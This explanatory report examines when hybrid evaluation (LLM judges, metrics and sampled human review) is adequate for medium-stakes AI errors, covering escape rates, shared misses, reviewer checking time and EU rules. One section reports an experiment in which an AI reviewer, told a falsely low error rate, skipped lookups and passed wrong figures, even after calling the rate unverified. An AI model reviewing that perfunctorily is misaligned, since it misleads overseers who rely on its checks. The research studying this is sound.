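# Human review as a safeguard for medium-stakes AI errors, and when hybrid evaluation is adequate

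## The two human jobs, the three uses and what medium stakes means

In hybrid evaluation, automatic metrics and an LLM judge (a large language model that grades another model's output) score most or all of an AI system's outputs, and people grade a sample. This costs far less than paying experts to read everything, but it is less exact. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), researchers asked eight language models whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct, and even the best model was often wrong.

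Teams that deploy AI systems often accept an evaluation that misses some errors because a person will read each output before it has any effect. A manager reads a meeting summary before sending it round, a tutor or the student reads an explanation of a mathematics problem, and a developer reads a suggested code change before merging it into the shared codebase. If those readers catch the errors the evaluation misses, the evaluation does not have to be very good.

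### The argument for cheaper evaluation

Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An error in this use costs a bounded amount.
2. A person reviews each output before anyone uses it.
3. That person catches most of the errors.
4. So cheaper evaluation is enough.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) describes human review as a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, reports that human review before use is the most commonly proposed safety measure for AI in high-stakes settings. The argument here is more modest because it concerns less serious errors, but it depends on the reviewer in the same way.

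A person may not really review each output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to give named people the task, train them and allow them time. Organisations usually don't do this for a meeting summariser or a study chatbot. The "reviewer" is whoever is using the tool, so assuming that each output is reviewed means guessing how carefully that person reads.

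The premise that reviewers catch most errors needs empirical support, and having an approval button does not provide it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a person who approves an AI agent's high-level plan but cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level step, because the plan does not show that value. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability mechanisms for language-model applications, distinguishes substantive review from ceremonial sign-off. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that substantive review decays into sign-off when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, makes this decay more likely.

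There is also an objection in principle, which *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* presents as a dilemma. If people can verify an AI's analysis without redoing it, they hardly needed the AI, and if they cannot, they must redo the work and so save no time. This seems too strong as a general rule, because checking sometimes takes much less effort than producing. Someone who sat through a meeting can check a one-page summary from memory in a couple of minutes, and a developer can run tests. But the dilemma is a serious problem for a student reading an explanation of something they do not yet understand.

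### Reviewing an output and measuring a system

Another problem is that the phrase "human in the loop" covers several different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three traditions: aviation, where a person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises an action; and machine learning, where people supply data for further training. Two jobs matter for the argument above. In downstream review, a person reads an individual output and may correct or reject it before use. In a periodic human check, people grade a sample of outputs to measure the system's quality or to correct the judge.

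Gaube and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. In "real-time oversight", a person changes single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In "systemic oversight", a person watches behaviour across many cases, as when a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it.

A periodic check does not correct the outputs it doesn't sample. If a team grades 200 of its 10,000 summaries each month and 5% of all summaries are defective, it should find about 10 defective ones. That is a reasonable basis for an estimate, but about 490 others go out uncorrected. Better statistics do not help with this. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to combine human ratings with a judge's ratings so that fewer human ratings are needed. In one of Kim's examples, 65 human ratings alongside 2,000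 judge ratings give the precision of 200 human ratings, provided that the judge's scores account for 70% of the variance in the human ones. But people then read only 65 outputs instead of 200, so they catch fewer defects. A periodic check protects users only indirectly, when someone uses the result to improve the system for next month.

Downstream review has the opposite gap. Reviewers' corrections don't show how many errors they missed. If reviewers correct 300 defective summaries in a month, they may have caught 60% of 500 and let 200 through, or caught 20% of 1,500 and let 1,200 through. Naito puts this algebraically. With V outputs, an error probability p and a probability d that review detects an error, the institution sees V × p × d errors, while V × p × (1 − d) pass unseen. From the corrections, the institution can estimate only the product of p and d. If corrections fall by half,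 the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. To find out which, someone has to check periodically for errors the reviewers missed.

The person who assesses the AI should preferably not be the person who uses its output. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction between a person whose work is a necessary step in producing the output and one outside the process who can correct it. On this account, effective assessment needs judgement at least partly independent of the system. A manager who drafts from the AI's summary every week has lost some of that independence and will have difficulty estimating how often the summaries mislead.

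### What makes the stakes medium

Medium stakes means that an undetected error has a real but bounded cost, and that someone can usually find it and undo it later. Four tests make this concrete:

- **Size of the loss.** How much could one undetected error plausibly cost?
- **Reversibility.** Can someone undo the consequences, and not only correct the text?
- **Later discovery.** How likely is somebody to come across the error in the ordinary course of things, and how soon?
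- **Notice.** Can the person who suffers the harm tell that something is wrong?

Reversibility is easy to overrate, because people must still be able to undo an error with little loss when they discover it. Naito recalls a 2020 research paper, based on data that nobody could verify, that led the World Health Organization to pause one arm of a major drug trial. The journal later retracted the paper, but the trial had already lost time.

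A summary of a routine project meeting passes all four tests fairly comfortably. A typical defect gives a task to the wrong person or reports a tentative idea as a decision, and the result is some wasted work and an awkward email. Several people at the meeting know what was said, and the person who receives the wrong task is likely to object. Colleagues who were absent are less likely to notice an error, since they have nothing to compare the summary with. If the same software summarises a home visit for a care record, the summary fails all four tests. Within hours, the next carer may give a wrong dose or overlook an allergy that the summary omitted, the injury may be permanent, and the patient may never see the record.

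With a mathematics explanation, the human job most likely to fail is noticing the error. A student who reads that one may cancel terms across a sum can't see the mistake, because they asked in order to learn the rule. The use still counts as medium stakes if the student goes on to do exercises with known answers, or a teacher sees the work, and the misconception comes to light within days or weeks. If the model makes the same mistake for thousands of students, the total loss is large even though each student loses little. A graded exam doesn't leave those days or weeks for correction. If the AI awards the marks, an error goes into a result that affects the student's next course or qualification, and a student who sees only the mark may have no reason to question it.

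Whether an error in a code change is medium-stakes depends on what the code does. If a bug makes an internal dashboard sort its columns wrongly, users soon complain and a developer restores the previous version, though this does not restore data that the faulty version overwrote. A flaw in authentication code, which decides who may log in, can leave every legitimate login working normally, so tests pass and users see nothing wrong. An attacker may be the first to discover the flaw, and no one can undo the theft of data.

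The AI may be equally accurate in the ordinary and the dangerous version of each task. The versions differ in how the AI is used, so a team cannot assess the stakes once for a product and then let customers use it for any purpose.

### Where EU law draws the line

European law also classifies by purpose. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 requires human oversight for those. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

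Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, treat human involvement as a duty that follows from the classification. A provider can claim an exemption if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and the human role may help to show that. Systems that profile people do not qualify. The argument for cheaper evaluation nearly reverses the Commission's reasoning, since it uses the reviewer's presence as a reason to require less.

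In education, the draft guidelines separate summative from formative assessment. Systems are high-risk if they grade work that counts towards a final result, or decide admission or the level of education a person may enter. A tutoring system that only gives feedback and guidance is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page describes a learning assistant that gives students feedback but is high-risk because the teacher also uses its end-of-unit reports in deciding grades. An ordinary meeting summary or code suggestion is not in itself a listed use, although a tool intended to evaluate staff from their meetings could be.

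None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

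### The basic rates and a running example

Testing the premise that a reviewer "catches most errors" requires a few rates, which apply to both human reviewers and LLM judges. The draft error rate, p, is the share of outputs that contain a defect before review. The detection rate, d, is the share of defective outputs that a check catches. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound outputs that a check wrongly flags. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are still defective after every check and that people then use. If there is only one check and someone repairs everything it catches, the escape rate is p × (1 − d).

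Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 AI-written summaries a month, and 5% of them are defective. Suppose also that its LLM judge catches 70% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Sound | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,300 | 8,700 | 10,000 |

If someone repairs every flagged defect and nobody reads the rest, 150 defective summaries go out and the escape rate is 1.5%. Only 350 of the 1,300 flags are correct, about one in four, so the reviewer will spend most of their time on sound summaries. The judge's raw output also overstates the defect rate, since it flags 13% of summaries when 5% are defective, and only a human sample would expose the difference. Overall accuracy is misleading too. The judge is right about 8,900 summaries, or 89%, but a judge that approved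 everything would score 95% while catching no defects.

The two rates of a check also trade off against each other. Signal detection theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people who check AI-assisted work, separates how well a checker can tell defective from sound (sensitivity, d′) from how readily the checker raises a flag. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(d) − z(f),

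where z converts a rate into its position on a standard normal curve. For this judge it is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. The best threshold depends on how common defects are and on what each kind of mistake costs. With 5% defective, and on the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal spread, the judge's present setting is right if missing a defect costs roughly ten times as much as a false alarm. That might be fair for meeting notes. If a miss cost a hundred times as much, as it could in a care record, the same judge should flag far more freely. It would then catch about 97% of the defective summaries and wrongly flag about half of the sound ones, and people would have some 5,300 flagged summaries to read each month instead of 1,300.

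## When review can make up for cheaper evaluation

In the running example, the LLM judge passes 8,700 summaries, and 150 of those are defective. Suppose the organisation repairs every defect the judge flags, asks a person to read the summaries it passes, and can tolerate an escape rate of 1%, or 100 defective summaries a month. If the reader catches 60% of the 150, 60 escape and the rate is 0.6%. If the reader catches only 20%, 120 escape and the rate is 1.2%. The reader must catch at least a third of the 150 to keep the rate within 1%.

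With two checks, the escape rate is

p × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂),

where p is the draft error rate, d₁ is the judge's detection rate and d₂ is the reader's detection rate on the defects that the judge has passed. In the better case this is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.006. It is easy to use the wrong figure for d₂. A team that tests its readers will probably use a general sample of defective summaries, and the result does not reveal how they do on the judge's leftovers.

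Say the readers catch 300 of all 500 defective summaries in such a test, which is a detection rate of 60%. That result fits both cases:

| | Caught among the 350 the judge flags | Caught among the 150 the judge passes | Caught in total | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's misses unrelated to the judge's | 210 | 90 | 300 | 60 |
| Reader and judge miss many of the same defects | 270 | 30 | 300 | 120 |

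The judge's detection rate is 70% and the reader's is 60% in both rows. Those rates are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 150 escapes, so the team can't tell from them whether it is within its tolerance.

### Defects that both checks miss

The judge and the reader can miss the same defects even if neither influences the other. Suppose 300 of the 500 defects are easy to see, such as a task given to the wrong person, and 200 are hard, such as a decision left out of the summary, where nothing on the page looks wrong. The judge misses 5% of the easy defects and 67.5% of the hard ones, while the reader misses 8% and 88%. Their overall miss rates are still 30% and 40% respectively, as before. But the judge has already removed nearly all the easy defects, so the reader gets 15 easy ones and 135 hard ones, and misses about 1 of the easy ones and 119 of the hard ones.

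Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, gave the general formula when they studied radiologists who use software to find cancers on X-rays:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance.

The covariance measures how far the two chances of a miss rise and fall together from one case to the next. Here the product is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and the covariance is also 0.12. They add up to 0.24, so 24% of defects, or 120 out of 500, get past both checks. The covariance can also be negative, if the reader tends to do better on cases where the judge does worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, uses a coincident-failure ratio instead. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means they tend to coincide. For the judge and the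 reader, the ratio is 0.24 / 0.12 = 2.

A check's average accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. Strigini and colleagues give a numerical example, with invented but realistic figures, of a radiologist using software to detect cancers. When the software missed a tenth as many of the easy cancers, which were 90% of cases, the share of cancers the radiologist missed fell only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowered it from 18.9% to 17.1%, because those were the cases where the radiologist depended on the software.

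Misses can overlap heavily in practice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to give second readings of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either another radiologist or an AI. When the first reader had found a cancer, the second reader missed it in 13 of 316 readings. When the first reader had missed it, the second reader also missed it in 32 of 52. The coincident-failure ratio was about 5. Difficult cases may not explain all of this overlap, because the second readers could see the first reader's marks and may have anchored on them. A person who sees a judge's flags could anchor on them in the same way.

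Other results suggest less overlap between what people and AI catch. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and AI models tried to spot synthetic images offered as legal evidence. Whether a person was right about an image correlated only weakly with whether a model was right (0.26 to 0.34), while the models correlated strongly with one another (0.66 to 0.84). *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of instruction files for AI agents. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. About a quarter of the human comments pointed out something missing from the file, compared with 5% of the AI comments.

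But studies that start from what one side caught cannot count what both missed. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* has the same limit, because all 26 of its cases were disagreements between the AI and the human readers. Among these, the cancers that the AI missed were much smaller than those that people missed (a median of 9 mm against 21 mm). Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, came closer to counting the errors that both sides missed in medical chatbot answers. Their LLM judge flagged possible errors in 389 sections that the human annotators had passed, and the annotators caught some errors that the judge had missed. In 35 more sections, neither marked an error, although the researchers' prompts should have produced one.

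So the overlap between people and judges varies a good deal by task, and a team has to measure it on its own outputs. Adding a second LLM judge may not avoid this problem, because judges tend to fail together. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), LLM judges grading answers to riddles shared about two-thirds of their errors. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of model built for making decisions. Programs that AI agents write separately for the same task can also fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), at least two programs failed on 429 test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

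### How long a sensible reviewer checks

The calculation so far treats the reviewer's detection rate as fixed, but it depends on how long the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a reviewer should look to minimize the total time lost.

A draft is defective with probability p. If it is, the chance that the reviewer finds the defect within t minutes is

s(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ),

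where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. Lijo borrows this exponential curve from the theory of search that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946. It describes someone who looks steadily with no idea where the target is, so that each further minute has the same chance of success if the earlier ones have failed. With κ = 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of defects and a ten-minute check finds 86%.

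A defect that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later on, often of someone else's time. The expected total is

t + p × [s(t) × R + (1 − s(t)) × c].

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute. The chance that the next minute turns up a defect is roughly (p/κ) × e^(−t/κ), and each find saves c − R minutes. Setting the product of these equal to 1 and solving for t gives the best checking time:

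t* = κ × ln(p / p*), where p* = κ / (c − R).

Here p* is the break-even error rate. If the draft error rate is below p*, even the first minute of review costs more than it saves, so the reviewer should not check at all.

Lijo works this out for κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so that an escaped defect takes ten hours to put right. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. At a draft error rate of 5% the reviewer should check for 5 × ln(5.9), or about 9 minutes. The share of drafts that are still defective afterwards is p × e^(−t*/κ), and if one substitutes t* into this, p cancels and only p* is left. With these costs, the formula gives:

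| Draft error rate | Best checking time | Share of defects caught | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

If a better AI system cuts the draft error rate from 20% to 2%, the reviewer spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking each draft, but just as many defects escape. Lijo describes the result as "faster, not cleaner" work. The reviewer stops when the remaining chance of a defect is too small to justify another minute of checking, and that point depends on the costs of checking and of errors, not on the draft's initial quality. Fewer defects escape only when the draft error rate drops below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking drafts at all.

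Under these assumptions, a team that tolerates an escape rate of, say, 0.5% can meet that target by buying a better AI system only if fewer than 0.5% of the drafts are wrong before review. Quicker checking can also meet the target. If linking each sentence of a summary to the relevant point in the meeting transcript halves κ to 2.5 minutes, the break-even error rate and the escape rate both fall to about 0.42%.

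The same formula applies to the 8,700 summaries that the judge passed, of which 1.7% are defective. With Lijo's costs, the reader should spend about 3.6 minutes on each, or about 515 hours a month. This would let through 74 of the 150 defects, for an overall escape rate of 0.74%. But if the judge's misses are hard for people too, κ will be higher for this pile. With κ = 10, the break-even error rate rises to 1.7%, almost exactly the rate of defects in the pile, and the best checking time drops to about ten seconds. Then 147 defects escape, or about 1.5% of all summaries. Shared misses make the remaining defects harder to find and also reduce the time worth spending on the search.

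### What the result depends on

Lijo gets exact formulas by assuming that each draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs work, that there are no false alarms, and that the reviewer sets a checking time in advance and sticks to it. The escape rate is constant only because the detection curve is exponential and the checking time is fixed. If the reviewer instead stops at the first defect found, the escape rate is 0.84%, 0.77% and 0.60% at draft error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, so slightly more defects escape with better systems. The escape rate also changes with the draft error rate under other detection curves. These changes are small compared with the effect of the reviewer having different costs in mind or misjudging the error rate.

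The reviewer in the model counts all the time lost to an escaped defect, including other people's, but real reviewers may not. If the organisation loses 600 minutes to an escaped defect but the reviewer expects to lose only 60 of them personally, the reviewer's own break-even error rate is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At a draft error rate of 5%, this reviewer will rationally check nothing, and all the defects will escape.

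Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this conflict of interest in general. In their model, a worker can do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking, and the employer has more at stake than the worker. Small differences in how well a worker can spot errors lead to abrupt switches between these options. A more capable AI can make the result worse because people who are bad at checking may stop doing the work themselves. To illustrate how the model could use real data, Huang and colleagues apply it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both alone and with AI. The clinician was about a third faster with the AI but slightly less accurate. Under the model's assumptions, this implies that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors.

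*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) finds that better advice can lower the quality of final decisions even without a conflict of interest. Gathering information takes effort, and advice that strongly shifts a person's beliefs can lead them to skip further tests or searches before the advice is accurate enough to replace that work. This is more pessimistic than Lijo's result, where a better system at least does not harm a well-informed reviewer. Both results imply that a team should record how much its reviewers check, as well as what they decide.

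### What over-trust costs

Over-trust means acting as if the AI's error rate were lower than it is. Suppose the reviewer believes that the rate is p/m when it is really p. They check for κ × ln m minutes less, and m times as many defects escape. The extra escapes are (m − 1) × p* per draft, and each costs c − R minutes more than if the reviewer had found it. Since p* × (c − R) = κ, the extra escapes cost κ × (m − 1) minutes. Subtracting the checking time saved leaves a net loss of

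κ × (m − 1 − ln m).

With κ = 5 and a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, the loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. But anyone who measures only the reviewer's time will record a gain of about 12 minutes, because the losses occur later and elsewhere. If the reviewer instead thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is, the loss is only 7 minutes, so Lijo advises erring "in the paranoid direction".

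The 33.5-minute figure applies if the draft error rate is above 8.5%, where an over-trusting reviewer still checks a little. In the running example, the rate is 5% before the judge evaluates the drafts, and a reviewer who thinks it is 0.5% will not check at all. Skipping the check saves about 9 minutes per summary but loses about 16 minutes overall.

The formula for the loss assumes an exponential detection curve, but the direction of the effect holds without that assumption. As long as a longer check never lowers the chance of finding a defect, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower will never choose to check longer. When Lijo tried two other detection curves, over-trust still made review strictly faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons.

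### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo then tested the prediction in 540 sessions in which AI models, rather than humans, reviewed AI-written drafts. Each draft was a short financial brief with nine figures: the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, for a quarter that ended after the models' training cutoff. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with transposed digits.

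The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that reached the client as ten hours lost. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) were defective.

When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model checked more as the rate rose, but more abruptly than the formula prescribes. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At a 2% error rate it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, at 5% it checked everything in about half, and from 10% upwards it checked everything in every review. Partial checks would have been useful, since the reviewer still caught about a third of the planted errors when Lijo limited it to a single lookup.

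To test over-trust, the prompt gave the defect rate as 3%, although 30% of the drafts were defective. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and let through errors in nine of the 12 defective drafts, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5% of all the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate for the same 40 drafts, the reviewer always looked something up and no wrong figures survived. Based on the time values in the prompt, the misinformed reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of losses.

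The reviewer had not become worse at recognising errors, since it corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Errors survived only when it looked up no such line. It helped little when Lijo, in another set of sessions, told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing, and an error survived in 17.5% of the briefs from those sessions.

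This is good evidence that a misleading error rate can disable an AI reviewer, which matters to anyone who gives an LLM judge information about the system it is grading. It is much weaker evidence about people, who are not given their costs in a prompt and rarely choose between checking every line and none. Lijo notes that consultants using GPT-4 on a task outside its abilities were also faster and more often wrong, though over-trust may not have been the reason. The experiment also does not test the "faster, not cleaner" result, because a full check of nine lookups always found every planted error, while the formula assumes that a search can always miss something.

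### When cheaper evaluation is enough

These results suggest a two-part condition. Hybrid evaluation with human review is adequate if

1. the upper confidence bound on the escape rate, multiplied by the cost per escape, is within the organisation's tolerance; and
2. finer evaluation would not change the decision to deploy.

The first part uses the escape rate because it reflects draft errors, shared misses and careless reading. If each escape loses 600 minutes, tolerating a 1% escape rate means accepting an expected loss of 6 minutes per summary. One way to set the tolerance is to compare that loss with the time the tool saves. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra defects that escape per task, compared with doing the task by hand. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall as long as each defect loses less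 than 600 minutes.

The upper bound allows for the chance that a sample contains unusually few defects. If auditors find 6 defects in 1,000 released summaries, the best estimate of the escape rate is 0.6%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.2%, so the team has not yet shown that it meets a 1% tolerance. If they find 12 in 2,000, the estimate is the same and the bound is just under 1%. Even a sample with no defects leaves the bound above zero. Lijo's drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that a system's error rate is below 0.85%, low enough to need no review, would take about 350 error-free briefs.

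An average cost per escape can hide a rare defect that costs far more. According to *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on experiments and evaluation in AI product development, rare but damaging failures can justify blocking a launch even when average quality improves. A team that expects such failures should do a separate calculation for them, using the cost and tolerance specific to those failures.

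The second part of the condition concerns the value of more information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss from making the best use of it. In the running example, suppose the tool saves 6 minutes per summary after subtracting the time spent on the judge and the readers, and the team thinks it equally likely that readers catch 60% or 20% of the judge's misses. The errors that readers miss then take up 3.6 or 7.2 minutes per summary, so the tool either saves 2.4 minutes or loses 1.2. On average it saves 0.6, so without more information the team would deploy it. If a test showed which catch rate was right, the team could drop the tool in the bad case, and the average saving would rise to 1.2 minutes. Over 10,000 summaries a month, the difference is 100 hours, which would justify a fairly thorough test.

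Only some tests are worth that much. If the team grades the judge more precisely and finds that it catches 72% of defects instead of 70%, either 56 or 112 defects escape, depending on the readers, so the team still does not know whether the number is above or below 100. It needs to test the readers on defects the judge missed. If it already knew that readers catch at least 40% of those, no more than 90 defects would escape. The tool would then be worth using, and further testing would not change that decision.

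Information is also useless if nobody can act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) makes this point formally, and describes a deployment where evaluation produced findings every two weeks but the product changed only three times in five months. The company may have preferred to bundle its changes, but more frequent evaluation would probably not have helped its users much.

Finer evaluation sometimes changes the decision. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, compares four models on several office workflows. One model scored 93% overall but only 32% on reconciliation, where it had to decide whether a financial statement balanced and, if not, by how much. A firm that wanted the tool for reconciliation and saw only the overall score would have deployed a model that was wrong on that task about two times in three.

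## What metrics and LLM judges catch, and how they decide what people see

The judge in the running example catches 70% of defective summaries, but that figure is an average over all kinds of defect. A real judge may catch most summaries that skip part of a conversation and hardly any that misrepresent what somebody meant. The errors that get through depend largely on what information each automatic check receives and what it compares.

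### What each check compares

Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE need a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. The software counts the words or short phrases that the AI's output shares with the reference and returns a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the reference is "The team did not approve the new budget". The summary "The team did approve the new budget" reverses the decision but scores 0.93 on the single-word version of ROUGE. The summary "Spending plan rejected by the group" is correct but scores 0.14.

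Embedding metrics such as BERTScore convert each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. They pair each word with the most similar word in the other text and average the similarities. Paraphrases therefore score well, but a wrong date or amount lowers the score only slightly, because "2021" and "2022" have very similar representations. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with handwritten cheques, where one misread digit can change the answer without much changing its overall meaning.

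Teams have reference texts only for a fixed set of test cases. These metrics can use those cases to show that a new version of the software is worse than the old one, but they can't pick out which of today's summaries a person should read, because nobody has written reference summaries of today's meetings.

Claim-by-claim checking works without a reference text. The software splits the summary into statements, searches the transcript for each one, and labels it as supported, contradicted or absent. A reader can go straight to the unsupported statements. But this check misses omissions. If the summary leaves out the client's threat to cancel, the transcript may still support every remaining statement.

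A unit test runs part of a program on chosen inputs, compares the results with the expected ones, and returns a pass or a fail. A function that averages a list of numbers can pass every test and still crash on an empty list if nobody tested one. Static analysis examines code without running it. The analyser that Liu and Gao (2026) built for *Trusting the Tool* lists each risky operation in a C or C++ function, such as reading an item from an array. For each operation, it returns the conditions that always hold at that point and any protection that seems to be missing, such as an upper limit on the item's position. It doesn't detect code that is safe but wrong, such as an invoice function that adds the tax twice.

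An LLM judge takes the output, instructions or a scoring rubric, and usually the source material, and returns a score, a preference or a written criticism. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a prompt for comparing two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. The model must briefly explain its choice, then print a letter for the better answer or for a tie. Because the judge processes meaning, it can in principle catch the reversed budget decision and the missing threat to cancel.

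A judge of this kind cannot check facts outside the material it receives. If someone in the meeting misquotes a contract, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake, and a judge that has only the transcript will pass it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a drug dose that has to match current prescribing information and a code patch that somebody has to run. The survey reviews newer judges that can search the web, open files or execute code before deciding. It compares five of them on three benchmarks and finds uneven gains.

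The more capable methods also cost more. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives rough figures from earlier studies. BERTScore correlates with human ratings at 0.40 to 0.60 and costs about 10 cents per thousand outputs. An LLM judge correlates at 0.70 to 0.85 and costs $10 to $50, while human evaluation costs $1,000 or more. The correlations vary a great deal by task, and a judge that correlates well with human ratings of overall quality may still miss particular kinds of error.

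### Which errors judges catch

On some tasks, the best LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on the accuracy of answers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The most human-like judges reached 0.78 to 0.82, and pairs of people averaged 0.80.

Results are much worse when the task is to find specific errors in a summary. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) used a Llama model to summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two trained annotators checked each summary for ten types of naturally occurring error. About 70% of the summaries contained at least one statement that misrepresented or added to the conversation, and 30% skipped at least one speaker's turn.

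The researchers then gave four LLM judges a definition and examples of each error and asked whether it occurred. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, on which guessing gives 50%. This is the average of the share of errors a judge detects and the share of sound summaries it passes.

| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a turn | 83% | 60% | 64% | 55% |
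| Puts turns in the wrong order | 78% | 73% | 73% | 54% |
| Presents a speaker's claim as fact | 78% | 57% | 52% | 57% |
| Names the wrong speaker | 71% | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Links details wrongly | 69% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Adds something nobody said | 63% | 65% | 62% | 50% |
| Changes the meaning | 55% | 52% | 52% | 48% |

The judge in the running example has a balanced accuracy of 80%, the average of 70% and 90%. Only one result in the table is better, so the example assumes a relatively accurate judge. All four judges performed close to chance at detecting changed meaning, which includes exaggerating a statement or turning a question into an assertion. Reporting a tentative idea as a decision in a meeting summary is the same sort of error. If a judge misses most of these errors, readers have to look for them in every summary, flagged or not.

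Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the judges tolerated changes in meaning that their annotators, who applied a fairly strict standard, did not. The conversations also had only two participants and were simpler than most meetings, and newer models may do better. A more detailed prompt, which replaced a basic definition of hallucination with the full list of relevant errors, did not help much. It raised balanced accuracy by one to three points for three judges and lowered it by three for the Llama judge.

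How closely LLM judges agree with people can also depend on the setting. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations, about half in retail and half in telecoms. People and judges gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns. But on safety around irreversible actions, the average human score in telecoms was 0.99, while the judges gave about 0.2. The gap was smaller in retail, where people gave 0.69 and the judges gave 0.51 and 0.43.

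Singh and colleagues think the rubric was ambiguous about cases such as a locked SIM card, where the safe course is to transfer the customer to a person. The LLM judges sometimes counted the transfer as good practice and sometimes as a failure to finish the job. They also scored agents too generously on reaching the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error. In telecoms, people gave an average score of 0.05 on this measure, while the judges gave 0.27 and 0.32.

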